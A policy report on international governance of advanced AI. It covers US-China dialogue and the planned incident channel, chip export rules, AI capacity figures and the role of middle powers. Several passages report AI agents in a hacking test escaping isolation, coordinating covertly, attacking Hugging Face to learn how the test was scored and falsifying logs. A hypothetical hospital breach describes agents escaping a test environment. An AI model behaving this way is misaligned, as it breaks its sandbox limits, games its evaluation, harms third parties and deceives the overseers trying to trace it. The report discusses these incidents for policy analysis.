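# Governing transformative AI: a US-China deal, a wider multilateral structure, and the place of middle powers

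## What is to be governed, and who has the capacity to build it

Transformative AI is AI that would affect the economy, security and politics about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments, the heads of AI companies and researchers disagree about which states should write the international rules for it. Some want the United States and China to settle the main points between themselves. Others prefer a US-led group of allies, a coalition of smaller states, or a worldwide institution under the United Nations.

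Superintelligence is a narrower term, for AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so an American document with that phrase in its title may cover ordinary systems. Rules written now would mostly apply to frontier models and compute. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the specialised chips, and the calculations done on them, that developers need to train and run models. As AI improves, a rule that names today's best models soon covers only mediocre ones. Many proposals therefore rely on a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers an agreed duty such as testing, notification or a halt.

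The case for expecting effects on this scale is that AI could greatly speed up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI contributes about as much research effort as humans do, the total would grow at close to AI's rate, and the paper's forecast is a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. At that pace the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The forecast depends on present trends continuing up to and past human level, and according to the paper, fields with slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. The most important point for diplomacy is that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them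 before the acceleration begins.

### Why one country's rules are not enough

Much of the harm that people fear from advanced AI would spread beyond the country that built it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new bioweapons and drone swarms, AI systems that escape control and overpower humanity, and a takeover by the people who control a superintelligence. Even countries with no AI industry are exposed to all of these risks.

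Smaller incidents drove the diplomacy, including the AI part of the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. AI agents also entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's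 public health insurance scheme. A government hit by such an intrusion needs to know quickly whose agents they are and whether anybody sent them. Governments can use an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, to get that information.

A government can license, inspect or fine AI developers on its own territory, but it has only indirect influence over foreign ones. It can set conditions on what they sell in its market, as the EU's AI Act does, or limit the chips they can buy. Neither measure stops a foreign laboratory from training a dangerous model or publishing it. Several strong developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to the research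 institute Epoch AI. If that lag persists, a country that forbids its own firms to release a capability may have only a few months before an equivalent is free to download from elsewhere.

Governments also fear falling behind. Suppose the American and Chinese governments can each either restrain their developers, for instance by holding back any model that has not passed safety tests, or let them race. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the American payoff first in each pair.

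| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States and China both hold back, both get the technology at low risk (3 points each). If both race, the risk is high and neither gains a lead (1 point each). If only one races, it takes the lead (4 points) and the other gets nothing (0 points). Each side scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, although both would get 3 by holding back.

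A promise of restraint changes these payoffs only if cheating is detected. Let *p* be the chance that the other side notices in time and goes back to racing. The cheat then gets 1 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 3*p*. That is less than the 3 for honest restraint when *p* is greater than one third, so much of the argument depends on verification, or checking that others are keeping an agreement. Even good verification does not guarantee a deal, because a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, so both have to move to restraint together.

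How well the table fits depends largely on the 4 and the 0. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) points out that neither Washington nor Beijing has settled on what winning means. Factions in both capitals variously define it as a decisive military advantage, a dominant share of the world market, or a sphere of influence held together by access to AI. If AI is mostly something to sell, like oil, then second place is worth much more than 0 and a country loses less by holding back. The lone racer's 4 is also doubtful, because a government that races alone may lose control of its own system. If that payoff is 2 instead, each side does best to hold back when the other does, even without inspectors, and the remaining problem is trust. People who disagree about how likely an AI takeover is will therefore assign different payoffs and want different treaties.

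Other countries do not appear in the table. They live with whichever cell the two governments end up in.

### Four designs

The proposals for international rules differ on who negotiates the agreement, who makes decisions under it, and whom it binds. These groups need not be the same. For example, a state that took no part in the negotiations may still join the agreement later, which is called accession.

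| Design | Who negotiates | Who decides afterwards | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China deal | The two governments | The two governments, each able to block | The two states and, through their own laws, their developers |
| US-led group of allies | The United States and states it chooses | The members, with most weight likely to lie with Washington | The members; China only if it accedes |
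| Coalition of middle powers | A set of states without either superpower | The members jointly | The members; American and Chinese companies only where they need something from those states |
| Worldwide institution | All or most states, usually under the United Nations | A common body, whose voting rules are themselves up for negotiation | Every state that joins |

The US-China deal is bilateral, an agreement or standing channel between those two states only. The US-led group and the middle-power coalition are minilateral groups, in which a small set of chosen states agree rules among themselves. The worldwide institution is multilateral, open to all or most states. In practice people combine these forms. A bilateral deal could later open for accession, and a group of allies could set technical standards that a UN body then adopts. But the order matters, because whoever writes the first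 text settles most of the terms, and latecomers can only accept or refuse them.

### Who has the chips and the models

Most published figures on national AI capacity come from Epoch AI, even when another organization presents them. The figures differ because they count different things. The newest, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by the company that owns them. An older Epoch AI estimate covers clusters of GPUs, the processors that run most AI. For models, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts releases in Epoch AI's list of notable models, and Epoch AI ranks models on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of ability.

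| What the figure counts | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by country where it ended up, since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10%, including chips made in China | about 18% |
| Leading AI chips by owner | End of 2025 | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% | under 25%, including other American firms |
| Performance of GPU clusters by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
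| Notable models released | 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each |
| Models at the very frontier of the Capabilities Index | 2023 to December 2025 | all | none | none |

The 75% and 15% shares are still the ones cited most often. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) use them in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* and add 5% for the EU. *Capability club*, an essay from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), says the two superpowers host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. The data behind the 75% and 15% are thin, so the customs-based shares are now the better ones to use. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025, cautioned that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. The data also cover only a small part of the world's computing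 power. For October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues show about 1.4 million H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million.

The gap between China's 5% by owner and 10% by location is smaller than it looks, because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share by owner to about 8 or 9%. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit, so Chinese developers can use still more, by an unknown margin. Even with both additions,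 China's total is not close to the American one, and domestic production will not change that soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The model counts need the same care. Epoch AI's staff select notable models for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for heavy citation, and Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if any author works at an institution there. The count of fifty against thirty therefore measures activity and is weak evidence of who is ahead. Other countries have a smaller share when models are weighted by computing power. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, summed the estimated training compute of the models in the same database and found that, as of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

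Sources disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones, if at all. According to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, though the margins of error just overlapped. Stanford's report, however, concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the report describes a lead that changed hands several times from early 2025 and stood at 2.7% for Anthropic's top model in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Fortune* that this finding uses scores from Arena, which asks people which of two models' answers they prefer. A model can therefore score well in conversation while lagging on hard technical work. The index is probably more relevant to rules about dangerous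 capabilities, but its Chinese comparison stops in December 2025. An American pause at some threshold would hold back the whole frontier for a while if the American lead is seven months, but only American companies if there is no lead.

The rest of the world is further behind in the number of models it releases than in their quality. France released one notable model in 2025. But Mistral Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, scored 135 on the index in May of that year, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed the previous September, according to Epoch AI's record of the frontier. This suggests a lag of about eight months, similar to China's, though the estimate rests on a single model with a wide margin of error.

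### Who counts as a middle power

A middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect international rules, such as Canada, Japan, India or Germany. The European Union usually counts as one too, though it is a bloc of states. The term became more widely used in January 2026, when Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged such countries in a speech at Davos to work together against coercion by the great powers. In AI, ECFR counts the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers. AI Frontiers' shorthand is the G20 without its two largest members.

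The shorthand fits badly because it includes Russia and Argentina but leaves out Taiwan, where one company makes almost every leading AI chip. It also leaves out Switzerland and Singapore, which by Stanford HAI's count have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world.

The deeper disagreement is about how much power these countries have. Abecassis and colleagues call them "AI bridge powers" rather than middle powers, and argue that they could build frontier models if they pooled their resources. They think that otherwise each country must choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and being weakened by going without. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the two superpowers. That count includes researchers who have emigrated to California, whom these countries might win back but don't currently employ.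 AI Frontiers is more pessimistic, arguing that middle powers control no compute, model weights or advanced AI systems, and depend on the great powers' trade policy for all three. That is too strong, given South Korea's five notable models and the French company Mistral. But the 18% of compute outside the two superpowers doesn't measure independence, because it is counted by location and American cloud companies own data centres in many countries. The best members for a coalition also depend on its purpose. India and Brazil would add diplomatic weight, while Switzerland might be more useful for training a frontier model.

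## What the United States and China have agreed so far

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed in writing to hold a dialogue about AI and to open an incident channel. American officials have also described understandings about "guardrails" and military decisions, but only in interviews and press remarks. Nothing agreed so far limits what either country may build.

### The talks of 2024

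American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides published no joint statement and did not hold a second round.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no legal force and included no way to verify compliance. But both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each can quote the commitment back to the other.

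### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said less specifically that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

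Both governments therefore back the dialogue, but Bessent is the only source for the protocol. The AI points that the governments published in September do not mention it.

### Washington, September 2026

The agenda for the AI talks shifted over the summer. In July, Asia Times (2026) expected the talks at Xi's coming visit to focus mainly on the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. When Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, they discussed how the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, a report in the Singaporean Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao.

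Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording is translated from Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a list of eight points of consensus.

| Point | White House | China |
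|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "established" | agreed to establish |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incidents | agreed to establish a bilateral channel for SI incidents | agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents |
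| Terminology | the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" | no mention |

Both lists include commitments to a dialogue and a channel. They differ slightly on timing, since the White House treats the dialogue as already established and would allow the next round before November. They differ more in vocabulary. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded to the new term, "SI", by saying that it respected the American wording and that the parties could go on seeking consensus, Lianhe Zaobao reported. This was a polite refusal to adopt the term. Since the Trump administration uses SI for AI in general, the two names probably cover the same systems. But if an official later took "SI incident" to mean only an incident involving superintelligence, many accidents with ordinary agents would fall outside the channel.

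The White House's phrase "the next exchange" implies an earlier one. On 24 September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Given the Geneva meeting in 2024, this can only have been the first under the current administration.

Both governments also announced faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text describes this as a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that the two armed forces are to sign soon. That item is separate from the one on AI and does not mention AI, although an AI incident involving weapons might well require both the military and AI channels.

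Trump played down the AI talks before and after the visit. Beforehand, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

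### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The official Chinese account is a Xinhua report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. Shortly after the meeting, the White House had not yet released a readout, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This section therefore compares the Chinese text with what American officials told journalists.

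| Subject | Chinese written account | American officials afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Xi: the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks | Trump: both leaders want some limits, "joint guardrails" |
| Human control | Xi: AI must always remain under human control | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions that use AI |
| Cooperation | Trump: more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence | Bessent: American laboratories must keep their lead |
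| Next step | An action plan for the relationship as a whole | Trump: joint work on reasonable rules for AI |

It is not known what the guardrails would contain. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum limits. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*. He repeated the promise at the White House the next day, again without saying what the guardrails would cover or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

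Bessent's account of the military understanding is more specific, but it contains two different rules. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If a missile-defence system picks its targets and fires within seconds, the first rule would require a person to be involved, but the second might not. Neither government has defined "major" or explained how anyone would monitor the arrangement (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

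Even a clear rule about human involvement might achieve little, because an officer who approved every machine recommendation within a second would satisfy it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make.

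VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, also notes that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. The closest China came in writing was Xi's general call for human control, and he had used almost the same words in Washington in September, so China's written position had barely changed when American officials announced a new agreement. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima sentence of 2024, but the evidence that China accepts it is much weaker.

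### Whether the channel works, and what Miami may add

The September announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report by the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue. So it remains uncertain whether officials held the November round and whether the channel is usable today. The Korea Times had taken the promised "next exchange" to be the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If that counts, the round took place, but as part of an hour of talks that also covered trade and Taiwan.

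A delay of this length would be normal. The presidents chartered a Board of Trade in May, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If an incident channel also took six months, it would open in late March 2027.

The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*. Neither report mentions a planned result on AI. If AI comes up, it will more likely be in a private meeting than in a G20 text, because Washington had thinned out the summit's agenda, as Patrick (2026) reported in July in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop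 for Trump-Xi meeting'*. Trade may take up much of the time, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### What an incident channel needs

A government can only warn another about an incident it knows of. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Some such rules exist. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to a state emergency office. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But California's reports go to a state government, which does not conduct diplomacy with China. The Chinese rules mainly cover organisations whose own networks fail or are attacked,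 so they might not require a developer to report that its AI agents had attacked someone else's network.

The two governments then have to agree on which incidents require a warning. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects them to concentrate on incidents with grave physical or economic consequences, such as an AI system accidentally disabling a hospital's computers. Bessent and He had spoken of incidents at the level of national security. If a stray American agent entered a Chinese ministry's website and left without doing damage, Triolo's trigger would require a warning, but Chan's probably would not. A low threshold gives earlier warning but leads to more false alarms and more disclosures to a rival.

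Someone who can understand the message must also be on duty. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would have to read logs and judge whether an agent was still running. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders. The staff therefore need a way to bypass the normal chain of command.

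The last requirement is to protect what the two sides tell each other. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A detailed warning would identify the model, the software flaw it exploited and how it got out of its test environment. A competitor could learn from the same details what the model can do and how to carry out the attack. To help the victim, a warning probably needs to include only which company the agents belong to, the fact that nobody sent them, which addresses to block and whether the company has shut them down. Officials could agree on a form for this before either side has an accident it might want to hide.

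### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose that in mid-December 2026 an American company is testing the hacking skills of its AI agents. Some of them reach the open internet through a badly configured server and break into the network of a large hospital in Chengdu. Patient records lock up, and the hospital starts turning ambulances away. Chan describes this kind of harm, and the escape resembles the one in July.

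The hospital reports the attack within hours, so the Chinese side learns of it first. Investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, and the traffic alone would not show which kind this was. The servers might belong to a criminal, an American intelligence agency or a careless laboratory.

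The process could stall at once, because the American company may not know what its agents have done. In July OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. If tracing an attack took that long again, the Chinese government would spend more than a week deciding how to respond while nobody in Washington could tell it what had happened.

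Suppose the company notices on the first day. It could call the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency or the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. The official who answers has no agreed threshold to apply. A hospital shutdown would meet Chan's standard, but the official might wait for somebody in Washington to decide it is a matter of national security, and might first want to know whether any patients have died.

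Another difficulty is that neither September text names an office to run the channel. Vice-Premier He negotiated it, the Foreign Ministry speaks for China on the dialogue, and the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services. An American official who called the wrong one would lose hours while the message travelled between ministries.

Then Washington must decide what to disclose. The flaw the agents used may exist in thousands of other hospitals, including American ones. Publishing it before a repair exists would endanger them, but withholding it would slow the recovery in Chengdu. Chinese officials must then decide whether they believe the attack was an accident, and the records that could settle the matter are held by the company whose agents may have falsified them.

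In practice Bessent would probably phone He, and that might go well because the two men have negotiated with each other all year. But Bessent could not call until somebody in Washington knew what had happened, so a direct line without reporting rules would save little time. Even reporting rules might not help if the agents ran on an open-weight Chinese model that an unknown person had downloaded, because the developer would have no record of its use.

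### Nobody in charge

The confusion about whom to call reflects how the two governments are organised. In May, CGAIG, a Chinese AI governance centre at Fudan University, relayed press reports that Bessent would lead the American side of the dialogue. His department, the Treasury, has no particular expertise in how AI models behave. The testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, with which Bessent has publicly disagreed over chip exports. Trump also replaced the White House's cyber director in November, after a series of technology outages.

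China divides the work too. Diplomats led its delegation in Geneva, He Lifeng handles the economic negotiations from which the channel emerged, and several ministries share regulation. Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, observed before the September summit that China had not published clear objectives for the dialogue and had left the United States to propose many of the agenda items. Without stated objectives, any ministry would struggle to prepare to run the channel.

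udn's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通*, a Taiwanese news report, names seven American and eight Chinese officials who sat with the presidents in Shenzhen, including both countries' chief diplomats and finance ministers. The list includes no defence officials or heads of AI or cyber regulators, although Bessent counted an agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements. The armed forces would have to carry out such an agreement, and it is unclear whether anyone had consulted them.

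This gap is the easiest to close. Each government could name one office, staffed around the clock, whose staff know which officials to contact. Neither would need to sign a treaty or reveal anything about its models.

### A ceiling or a first step

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In his view, the United States therefore sees little reason to accept limits, while China suspects that any limit would lock in its disadvantage. After the Beijing summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) took a similar view, expecting later talks to manage tensions and limit risks while the competition continued.

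Others put more weight on what small agreements can lead to. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. In the same VOA report, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing adds, in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*, that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability depend less on the two presidents' personal relations.

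These views are compatible as descriptions of the present. McGuire himself thinks the dialogue could build confidence and help each government understand the risks. They differ on whether a channel for reporting accidents makes later limits more likely. A government might well report accidents faithfully for years and still refuse any restraint on its own laboratories, because it sacrifices much less by issuing a warning after an accident than by slowing its programme.

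So far the written record supports McGuire's view. Since September neither government has published anything on AI beyond an exchange of views and a promised channel. A text on military decisions would be evidence against his view, because it would restrict what the two armed forces may do. The presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include such a text.

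## What the two governments want from international rules

The written agreements contain little, partly because the United States and China want different things from international rules. The American government wants to keep its lead in AI and rejects any international body with authority over American companies. The Chinese government wants a worldwide framework centred on the United Nations, more access to AI for developing countries, and fewer American restrictions on chips. Neither government has offered to slow its own developers.

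### The American case against global governance

In a speech to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Yaqi Li, who has held research posts at Fudan University and other Chinese institutes, recounts this in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) and sees it as a reversal of the two countries' roles two years earlier.

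The speech matched what the administration had done since taking office. Within hours of his inauguration, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety. The next month the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which 61 countries and blocs signed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told federal agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. When the UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the United States strongly objected, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

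Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

His usual argument is that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation’ of AI* (2026). A common limit does tend to hold the leader back more. If every country agreed not to train models beyond some level of ability, the limit would stop American companies first and give Chinese ones time to catch up.

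At home, the administration relies on promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord therefore gives American diplomats little to offer in negotiations with China, because a Chinese negotiator who accepted a limit on Chinese laboratories would want more than a voluntary promise that American ones would keep to the same limit.

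### Keeping the lead through chips

The United States uses binding law to control who gets advanced chips. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips or make its own (InfoCom, *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026). Those controls did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips abroad.

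On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), released a rule to close the gap. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day.

The rule applies to computing power sold to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100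 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so 12 million units is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing TechCrunch.

The threshold is low. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is nearly 900 times the threshold. The rule also adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting a training run among them. The developer could still rent smaller amounts of capacity at unconnected sites, which would be enough to serve customers but awkward for training a single large model.

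Enforcement depends on the supplier finding out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't disclose this, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The administration could therefore loosen or tighten the flow of computing power to China without writing a new rule, which would be useful in a negotiation.

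The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, so a Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence that an American competitor there can avoid.

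A related dispute concerns the copying of American models. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with its models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of the same practice in February 2026. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, since the copier needs little more than accounts with the American service. Distillation also weakens the American case for sharing safety information, because a company that suspects a rival of copying its models will not want to explain in detail how they work.

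### Why Washington still talks to Beijing

Talks about accidents and misuse fit the American position because they don't threaten the US lead in AI. The United States can warn China about escaped AI agents without limiting what American companies build. The protocol that Bessent described in May is about keeping strong models away from criminals and terrorists. Doing so might even protect the US lead, since laboratories would have to guard their models more closely.

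The Treasury has worked on both policies. BIS says the chip rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated the incident channel. The administration evidently does not think that tightening chip controls rules out talks about accidents.

Trump's "joint guardrails" are harder to reconcile with his speech to APEC on the same day. Perhaps he objects to rules that other governments can vote on but not to terms he negotiates himself. If so, the United States might accept a bilateral limit but refuse the same limit from the UN. But the guardrails are still undefined and may mean very little.

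### What China asks for

Chinese officials have presented the same set of initiatives in many forums. In its 2025 statement to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, China's delegation listed them: the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in 2023; a China-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024; and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. The delegation added that a few countries must not monopolise the development and governance of AI.

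China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day it proposed WAICO. Xinhua's English text, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an international public good. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for governance and calls for risk testing, threat information sharing and emergency response, the last two of which are close to what an incident channel does. It sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

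Much of what China offers developing countries is training. In June 2025, 39 people from 28 countries attended a course in Shanghai that China ran with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In July 2026 Xi promised 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and closer work with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union, InfoCom reported. These benefits are modest, but for a government with few AI specialists they are more concrete than most of what it hears at international summits.

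In that speech Xi also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others. Listeners could tell he meant the chip controls without his naming them. He contrasted a "symphony" of international cooperation with a solo by one country. The image also fits China's objection to technology groups such as Pax Silica, in which the United States and chosen partners cooperate on supply chains.

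In its texts, China calls for more AI, spread more widely, and doesn't propose a pause. At the July conference, Xi urged the world to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. These positions are much more consistent with Trump's remark that China wanted to leave the technology alone than with his later claim that it wanted to stop American progress.

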